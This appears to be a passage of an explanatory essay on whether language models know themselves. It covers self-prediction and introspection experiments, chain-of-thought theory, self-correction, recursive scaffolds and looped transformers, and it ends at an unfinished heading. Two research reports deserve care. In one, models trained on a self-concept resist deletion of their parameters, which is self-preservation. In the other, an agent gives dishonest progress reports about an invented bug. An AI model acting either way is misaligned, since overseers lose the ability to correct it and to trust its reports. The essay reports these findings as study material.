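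At first the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If these examples were the only source of knowledge, neither model should have a consistent advantage. But on kinds of prompt that were new to both, each model predicted itself better than the other did:

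| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (from Meta) | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o (from OpenAI) | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one model being a better predictor in general. More examples would not have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a third model, without any examples of predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

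Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves: the network starts to compute the answer it would give, then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. Such self-knowledge would be limited, because a model could have it without any description of itself, just as people can find out how they would pronounce a word by starting to say it. Self-simulation also gives a model little that it couldn't get by simply answering, and the researchers accept that their tasks have no practical use.

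The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on a more useful question, whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, or help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

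*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models and reached the negative conclusion in its title. It also points out a weakness in comparisons between two models. The second model may predict the first one badly only because it learned from different data or learns differently. This objection has less force against the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour, because that experiment doesn't depend on a second model. But the new training examples might have shifted both GPT-4o's answers and its predictions, without the predictions depending on the answers.

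Recent results also conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though this ability does not transfer easily between models or tasks. Blandfort and Pawar, in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), found almost no such access. They measured behaviour on nine tests in models from six laboratories. One test recorded, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. The models then predicted such rates, either for themselves or for "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

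| Information the model received | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model's own answers about itself predicted its behaviour less well than the average of other models' answers about themselves (0.24 against 0.35). The most capable models were no better at reporting on themselves than the small ones. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" rather than about a generic agent was to lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15.

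On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so self-knowledge could have helped the models predict their own behavior. But those tests involve long interactions and the models were given only the opening, so their predictions may have failed partly because the rest was hard to forecast. The positive and negative findings are compatible if a model can simulate its next few words but stores little information about how it tends to behave.

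### Detecting a change in its activations

A more direct way to test introspection is to change a model's internal state and ask about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models at Anthropic, the company that develops them. He recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that represents bread. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one, and meanwhile changed the activations h at one layer to

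h + s × v,

where s is the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It had to do so before mentioning the word, so it could not infer the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards yes.

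The ability depended heavily on how Lindsey asked. When he did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, did no better than chance. So this form of self-knowledge doesn't seem to come from text prediction alone, although nobody trained the assistants specifically for the task.

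Other groups have found the effect in openly available models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but both often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, commonly "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the effect in a Qwen model and checked the probabilities behind its answers for signals too weak to show up in the text.

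The dispute is about what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had changed its activations. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often reported that someone had changed their activations in these trials too, even though the instructions asked them to tell the two cases apart. This suggests that the models detect that something is unusual, but not that someone intervened. The researchers couldn't test Lindsey's model because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

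Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. In one, a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for instance by presenting Rome rather than Paris as the capital of France. The model must then say which of three groups its internal state falls into, based on how strongly that state favours one city over the other. Llama was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing, was right 50% of the time, so success on this task doesn't require introspection.

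They also require the model to represent its states *as* its states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could detect injections without doing this. They compare the stricter standard with reflection in programming languages, which Smith designed 3-Lisp to support. The difference may matter less for capability, because even a crude rule could be useful if the model acted on its output.

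Lindsey found one case in which models seem to use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, and in the next turn the model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended. The model was apparently comparing the word with what it had been about to write. This might help a model resist people who insert words into its replies, though the experiment measured only what the model said about the word.

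### A workspace without a self

In July 2026 Anthropic announced evidence that language models contain something like a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the work in plain language, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the experiments.

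The method finds words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects a general readiness to say a word and not its role in one text. Multiplying h by J, and then by the table that normally converts final activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words.

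For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer to match the new concept on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also suppressed the workspace as a whole by removing the ten most active word representations at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of a smaller model with its workspace intact. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge or on judging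 whether a text was favourable. On mathematics problems, it fell much less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

The workspace is clearly very useful, but it is not a self-model. Most of what it holds in these experiments is about spiders, countries or sums, and suppressing it removes whatever is most active. Suppression also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of other people's experience.

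The workspace already exists in a model trained only to predict text, but it shows no particular point of view until later training gives it the assistant's. Researchers told a model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the workspace anyway. The word "damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials with the assistant, compared with 30% with the model trained only to predict text. The paper treats this cautiously as a sign of self-monitoring, since the word may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. The workspace therefore comes first and self-related content later, as we would expect if self-description is a by-product, which is Aaronson's view.

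Introspective reports may depend on the same general resource. The researchers split representations of concepts into a part inside the workspace, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced one part with the matching part for another sport. The new concept appeared among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside part, and in 5% when they swapped the outside part. A model that reports what it is "thinking" may be drawing on the same workspace it uses to work out how many legs a spider has, with no separate mechanism for observing itself.

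### Confidence, abstention and search

The most obvious practical use of self-knowledge is to decide when not to trust an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

If c = 1, a wrong answer loses one point, a right answer earns one and declining to answer scores zero, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Answering everything earns an average of 0.2 points per question. Answering only the easier half earns 0.4, although the model then gives 45 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 60.

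This gain requires the model to tell the two halves apart, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with, say, 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. The model in this example would be perfectly calibrated if it assigned 60% confidence to every answer, but its confidence wouldn't help it choose which questions to answer.

Self-knowledge can also help a model decide when to use a tool. Suppose wrong answers now carry no penalty, and a search raises the chance of a correct answer to 95% but deducts 0.1 points. Always searching scores 0.85 points per question, and searching only on the harder half scores 0.875. If each search deducts 0.3 points, the scores are 0.65 and 0.775. Self-knowledge therefore helps much more when the deduction for searching is larger, and a comparison with a model that never searches would exaggerate the benefit of self-knowledge.

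Language models have some of the information they need. Text prediction rewards a network for giving accurate probabilities to the next token, and models trained only this way give well-calibrated probabilities for it. Binder and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models can tell whether they know an answer before they give it. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to do that in 2022. They also compared a model's predictions of what it knew with another model's predictions of the same thing, and the results were mixed but generally favoured self-prediction. Their models were only about as capable as GPT-3, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

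A useful confidence estimate may not require knowledge of the particular model, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of which subjects a model does well in, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Models that saw the exact questions predicted their own results with a correlation of 0.43, and did almost as well (0.40) when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. The average of other models' actual results correlated with a model's results at 0.83. A system that decides when to abstain by subject would therefore do better to use other models' results than the model's own predictions.

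Self-knowledge could help with individual facts, since two equally capable models may have learned about different minor composers. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare a version of a system that abstains or searches based on its own confidence with one that does so based on a second model's estimate of the question's difficulty. The same comparison would suit CoRefine, a method that saves computation by using a model's confidence to decide when to stop revising.

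Training can improve self-knowledge, at least narrowly. In one of Binder and colleagues' tests, Llama had to predict how often each possible second character would appear when it named an animal. Training on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, whereas training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the model partly describes its earlier behaviour. The gains did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

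### Removing the representation

The decisive test of whether a model uses its self-knowledge is the ablation suggested earlier, which removes the model's representation of itself and checks whether performance on ordinary tasks drops. Since removing almost any representation may do some damage, researchers would also need to test, as separate controls, the removal of an unrelated representation that is equally active and of a representation of another agent's abilities. If performance fell much further without the self-representation than in either control, the model would be using it. As with an attention schema, though, a model trained without a self-representation might have performed just as well.

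Suppressing the workspace does not isolate the effect of self-knowledge, because it removes information of every kind. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) comes closer. It identifies a direction in the activations through which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and removes it in 19 models. No more than 14% of the influence remained in any of them. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 9% in 14 of the models and by 15% to 86% in four others. In Gemma-2-27B, it rose to 15 times its former level, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 23 points.

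According to the paper, the direction carries a general tendency to answer yes or no as well as a record of the model's own answers, and the rise in Gemma's perplexity comes from the first token of the text, which many models attend to heavily for reasons unrelated to its meaning. This explains the damage to Gemma better than the idea that the model needed the record. The 14 models with little damage are more informative, because they can apparently predict text almost as well without this link to their earlier answers, though such a link is much less than a self-model.

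Two other experiments show that self-related training can change behaviour. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on different statements of what they are, such as that the model *is* its parameters and ends when they no longer exist. Models trained on that statement refused to let someone delete the parameters 45 percentage points more often than before, although none of the training examples mentioned preferences or actions. The self-description changed what the models protected but not how well they solved problems.

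In the other experiment, from the workspace paper, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to reply with a reflection on its principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word representations related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. This is close to what a decisive test would need to show, because the removal reversed most of the gain and did no other visible harm. But the representations were of ideas such as honesty and truth, not of the model itself, and the gain was in honesty rather than capability.

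It isn't clear whether anyone has yet removed a language model's representation of its own abilities and measured what else it could no longer do. Researchers could start by using the workspace method to remove only words such as "AI", "assistant" and "bot", which appear in the workspace at the beginning of a reply whatever the prompt is about. They could then repeat the tests they ran with the whole workspace suppressed. If the model's performance didn't change, that would show only that it doesn't need a label for itself. The model's knowledge of which problems it tends to get wrong would be harder to find, since that knowledge may not correspond to any single word.

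## Does a language model gain from reading its own output?

A language model may have little information about its own activations, but it can always read what it has written. Developers use this ability by having models write out their reasoning before answering, correct their own drafts, or divide a long input among further calls to a model.

### Writing out the steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone makes 200 swaps, each between two cups. A person can follow the cups by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each swap. A language model that answers immediately can't do this, because a network with 28 layers has only 28 stages of calculation for the whole list of swaps. As a shortcut, early layers can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, and later layers can combine the pairs into fours. But this takes more layers each time the list doubles in length, so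 any fixed number of layers would be too few for a long enough list.

If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, it needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap to continue. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the list. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gain from reading their own output. In the table, n is the length of the input in tokens.

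| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel operations can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no known problem where the steps help |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
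| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

Their general result, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right-hand side, is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

Here CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set of problems that Turing machines can solve in about t steps. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

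Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of the left-hand side uses the written tokens as a Turing machine's memory. Each token records one step: the symbol the machine writes, its new state, and the direction it moves along the tape. To find out what is on the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up all the movements so far and looks for the last token that wrote there. Transformers compute averages more easily than sums, so position 6 appears as 6/10 after ten steps and as 6/20 after twenty. The proof therefore stores the pairs (6/10, 1/10) and (6/20, 1/20), which match when rescaled to a standard length because both are multiples of (6, 1). According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps.

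Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer of constant size can solve some basic mathematical problems by writing derivations in ordinary notation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let a network with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

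The extra power depends on the tokens carrying information from the last layer back to the first. Identical filler tokens would also let the network do more arithmetic, but they would carry no such information, so they would not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Voting among immediate answers doesn't lengthen it either. On a problem like the cups, written steps may therefore achieve what no amount of voting on immediate answers can.

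These theorems describe what a network could do with ideal weights, which training may not find, so the gain in practice has to be measured. The proofs also simplify how transformers attend to earlier tokens, and the limits on immediate answers depend on unproven conjectures that most experts believe. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that written reasoning works by making a model imitate familiar patterns of argument. If so, a model may fail on unfamiliar problems or produce fluent imitations of bad arguments. This is compatible with the theorems, since an imitated step can still contain a correct intermediate result.

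### The rise after September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes them as models that get extra time to generate and refine reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI trained them to do this, partly with reinforcement learning.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks such changes with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

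expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, which is possible because different models have taken many of the same tests. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

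On this scale, o1-preview scores 135.8 in data from 1 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 132.2 to 139.3. The estimate changes as Epoch revises the index, and Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page has given it as 134. On a benchmark of difficulty 130, a rise from 130 to 135.8 on the index would raise the expected benchmark result from 50% to 77% if the benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, or to 61% if it were as shallow as WeirdML, a programming test.

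This gap of 5.8 points overstates what reasoning added. Models without reasoning training were also improving by about 6 points a year, and their trend had reached about 132.6 when o1-preview came out. Epoch's 90% range for the next model without reasoning training extended to about 137.7, so o1-preview was not clearly above the old trend. The full o1 was clearly above it, scoring 142.7 in December 2024, when the top of the range was about 139.2. The best reasoning models have since gained about 14 points a year. The evidence for a jump therefore comes more from o1 and its successors than from o1-preview.

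The cause of the faster progress is harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures, and the best-fitting pattern was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. But developers started having models write out their reasoning in the same few months that they started using more computation to answer questions and more reinforcement learning in training. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend includes all other improvements since then.

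Pairs of similar models give a better comparison. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day in July 2025. The "Thinking" version scores 144.8 on the index, and the "Instruct" version scores 139.0. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7, and the model it is based on, DeepSeek-V3, scores 133.1. However, V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. These gaps are about as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, but general progress over time explains much less of them.

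Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows an even closer comparison, because users can switch its extended reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match various reasoning models on mathematics and science tests, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. For Claude, reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Since the two gains multiply, each would be roughly threefold. But extended reasoning made Claude write 10 to 20 times as much, so this comparison doesn't show whether one long chain of reasoning is better than a vote among many short answers that use the same total compute.

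The gains varied by task. On a set of hard competition problems, o1-preview scored 82% and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 51%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 50% and 49%. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined, and hardly any on creative writing or working out where someone took a photograph. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics. Another possible reason, based on the theory of written steps, is that recognising a place may not require a long series of dependent steps.

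### Self-reference or feedback?

Written reasoning is therefore probably the most valuable loop in current language models. Developers now train models to do this, so if written reasoning counted as self-reference, Aaronson's claim that nobody needed to build self-reference in would look much weaker.

The theorems support his description of autoregression as dynamical feedback. The tokens describe cups in the cup example and a tape in the Turing machine proof, rather than the network.

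Like a model reading its own output, people who think aloud use their own words to decide what to think next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws this comparison and suggests that, at best, a chain of thought could serve as a log of a system's thoughts. A model that consults an accurate log of its own thinking is using a description of itself. But according to the same paper, making chains of thought more faithful and complete would be very difficult. Even a perfect log would mostly describe the problem being worked on, such as where some cups are, rather than the thinker.

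Some sentences in a chain of thought are about the model's own work, such as "my last two attempts failed because I assumed x was positive". Such sentences are self-referential, but a note about another solver's failed attempts would rule out the same approach.

The swap test suggested earlier for self-review would also work here, using half-finished solutions by the model and by an equally accurate one. Reinforcement learning could make the model better at using its own partial solutions, because it rewards notes that help that model, whether or not others can use them.

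### Correcting a finished answer

Two methods from 2023 made self-review popular. In Self-Refine, a model reviews and rewrites its own answer without additional training. In Reflexion, an agent writes a note about why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. Self-Refine relies on the model's own criticism, while in many of the original Reflexion tests the agent learned from its environment that it had failed.

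Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models they tested struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes performed worse after trying.

Some arithmetic shows how reviewing an answer can do harm. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. If a review repairs 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains 5 and loses 7.5. In general, let a be the model's accuracy, f the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Review helps only if

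(1 − a)f > ab, or f/b > a/(1 − a).

If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, reviewing its answers raises its accuracy only if the review is more than 3 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. At 95% accuracy, the review must be more than 19 times as likely. A more accurate model therefore needs much better judgement to gain from review.

Language models seem to have more trouble finding errors than fixing them. According to the title of a paper cited in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), they "cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". The wording of the request may also matter, since "Find the mistake" implies that there is one and could lead the model to change a correct answer. Not everyone agrees that models are poor at self-correction, as the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*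 (2024) shows.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. If models had special insight into their own work, one would expect the opposite. One likely cause is that people usually correct text before publishing it, so training data contains few examples of writers catching their own mistakes partway through.

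Training can make self-review more useful. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on pairs of consecutive attempts at a problem. Rewarding a correct second answer can teach a model to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer. On mathematics problems, the original model's second attempts were worse than its first, while the trained model improved on its first attempts. SCoRe requires correct answers during training, but the trained model needs no outside feedback when it answers.

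Models trained to reason at length can make similar corrections before they answer, so self-review is no longer always a separate step. When it was added as a separate step in the 2026 experiments described earlier, the results were still mixed.

### Review with outside checks

Running a program's tests makes revision less risky, because the model can keep any program that passes. If the tests are thorough, the chance of breaking a correct answer (b) is close to zero, so even a small chance of fixing a wrong one makes revision worthwhile.

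But the tests would also help a model that never read its own work. Suppose it has a 30% chance of writing a correct program and makes up to three independent attempts, stopping when one passes. It will succeed about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If a version that reads its failed program and the error message succeeds 70% of the time within three attempts, the tests and retries account for about 36 points of the 40-point improvement, and reading accounts for the other 4. Reading might help much more on a long program with one small bug, where starting again would discard a lot of correct code.

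### Models that call models

A model can also read very long texts by dividing them up. Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and accuracy often falls well before the text reaches that limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, propose a scaffold that avoids putting the whole input into the window:

1. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the input is, shows it a short opening passage and explains how to access the rest.
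2. The model writes code to search the input or cut it into pieces. The code can call a language model on each piece, inside a loop if necessary, and store the answers in other variables.
3. The scaffold runs the code and shows the model only a short part of anything it prints.
4. The model writes more code until it has put an answer in a variable called `Final`, which the scaffold returns.

For example, to count the complaints in 10,000 customer messages, the model could write a loop that sends each message to a language model with the question "Is this a complaint?" and adds up the answers. An agent that had to write out every request separately could not do this for long.

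Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. BrowseComp-Plus provides 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, and requires combining facts from several of them. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires considering nearly every pair of entries. The table shows GPT-5's scores, with the average cost per task where they report one.

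| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, no calls to other models | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
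| Recursive scaffold, one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive scaffold, up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the input outside the context window. The scaffold does nearly as well without calls as with them, and OpenCode does slightly better than the one-level version.

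Recursion seems to help on the other two tests, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not give each method the same budget, but the costs are close enough for a useful comparison. On OOLONG, one level of calls raised the score by 20 points for six cents more per task. With only 50 tasks, a rough 95% interval for this gain is 1 to 39 points. On OOLONG-Pairs, calls raised the score and halved the cost, though this test has just 20 questions. One level of calls also cost less than keyword search on both tests and scored higher, probably because keyword rules are bad at judging meaning, while the calls let a language model read every line.

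Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell from 66 without recursive calls to 44 with up to three levels of them, and its score on OOLONG fell from 43.5 to 32. The model often made syntax errors, and each level of calls gave it more chances to make them. But its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 46 to 68.7.

The system is recursive in the programmer's sense, since the scaffold can call another copy of itself, but it doesn't examine itself. In the GPT-5 experiments, GPT-5 sent the pieces of the task to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, rather than to another copy of GPT-5. Self-knowledge could still help the system decide how to divide a task, since a good division depends on how much a single call can handle. Human help matters here too, since adding examples of divided tasks to the instructions greatly improved performance on OOLONG, even when the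 examples were unrelated to the task.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that require long reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with one level of calls. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score reached 65.6%. They didn't test a version without calls on these problems, so the improvement in chess may come just from letting the model write and run programs.

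## Do looped layers beat a plain network of equal cost?

A recursive scaffold repeats whole calls to a language model, whereas a looped transformer repeats a block of layers inside the network before it produces each token. A few opening layers process the text, the block then runs r times with the same weights, and a few closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

This is the kind of high-bandwidth loop that one reader of Hofstadter's interview hoped for, but a plain network passes just as much information from each layer to the next. Rerunning a block also takes as much arithmetic as running a new one of the same size, so a looped network should be compared with a plain network that uses the same amount of arithmetic on new layers.

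### What a repeated pass is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models from scratch to measure this. They ran the shared block r times, with r set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. A model with r = 1 is a plain network. Every model put each token through 20 layers: two opening layers, 16 middle layers and two closing layers. With r = 4, for example, the shared block has four layers and runs four times. Networks of the same width therefore did almost the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the looped ones stored fewer parameters.

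| Passes (r) | Layers in the middle block | Stored parameters at width 640 | Loss at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 98.3 million | 2.311 |
| 2 | 8 | 59.8 million | 2.340 |
| 4 | 4 | 40.2 million | 2.362 |
| 8 | 2 | 30.3 million | 2.403 |

The last column gives the average loss on new text, in nats (natural-log units), over three training runs at the best width for each design. The gap of 0.051 between four passes and one means about 5% higher perplexity. The plain network did best at all six compute budgets, the largest of which was about 50 times the smallest, and the gap always grew with the number of passes. When the researchers trained a plain model and a four-pass model with about 20 times the largest of these budgets, the gap was still 0.061.

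They then fitted one formula to all 116 results:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β).

- L is the loss on new text, and E is the part of it that no amount of training or extra parameters would remove.
- N_once is the number of parameters in the opening and closing layers, which run once.
- N_rec is the number of parameters in the shared block, which runs r times.
- D is the number of training tokens.
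- A and α describe how the loss falls as the network gets larger, and B and β describe how it falls with more text.
- φ describes how much a repeated pass is worth.

Four passes through a block would be worth four separate blocks if φ were 1, and only one if φ were 0. The best fit was φ = 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53), which makes four passes worth 4^0.46 = 1.9 blocks and eight passes worth 2.6.

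For example, in the four-pass network of width 640, which represents each token as a list of 640 numbers, the opening and closing layers have 19.7 million parameters in total. The shared block has 20.5 million, including a small layer that feeds the text back in before every pass.

- Stored parameters: 19.7 + 20.5 = 40.2 million
- Parameters it acts like: 19.7 + 1.9 × 20.5 = about 58 million
- Parameters it costs like: 19.7 + 4 × 20.5 = about 102 million

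So the looped network predicts text as well as a plain one with 58 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, but needs as much arithmetic as one with 102 million. That suits someone short of memory, but not someone short of compute. At the greatest width the researchers used, eight passes reduced the space for the weights from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes, with nearly the same arithmetic per token.

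The formula also shows no sign of a sudden gain from looping. Each doubling of the number of passes multiplies the value of the shared block by about 1.4 but doubles the arithmetic it requires.

### Better and worse loops

The value of φ depends on how the network is built and trained. Schwethelm and colleagues tried two changes that each lowered the loss, but one made the loop less valuable and the other made it more valuable.

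The first change was truncated training. Training normally traces the error back through every pass to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Truncated training does this only for the last half of the passes, which cut the arithmetic per training token by roughly 30%. The researchers used the saved computation to train on more text, which lowered the loss, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38. (The starting value is 0.45 rather than 0.46 because these experiments used only the four smaller budgets.) By the same calculation as before, the network of width 640 would now act like one with 54 million parameters instead of 58 million. The lower loss hid the fact that each pass was doing less.

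The second change, hyperconnections, gives the network two parallel lists of numbers to carry from one pass to the next, with learned weights for mixing them. This raised φ to 0.65, at which the same network would act like one with about 68 million parameters. With two passes, the looped model matched or beat the plain one at some budgets. However, the plain networks had no hyperconnections, which can also improve ordinary layers, so part of the rise in φ may come from an improvement that any network could use. Schwethelm and colleagues expect this effect to be modest, because other researchers have found that hyperconnections help more between passes than between layers.

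The φ of 0.46 therefore describes one design and may not hold for other looped networks. It is fairly robust for that design, since the researchers got 0.47 when they pooled runs with 18, 20 and 24 layers. A better design could reach a φ of 1, which would mean that a repeated layer is as good as a new one.

### Loops in mixture-of-experts models

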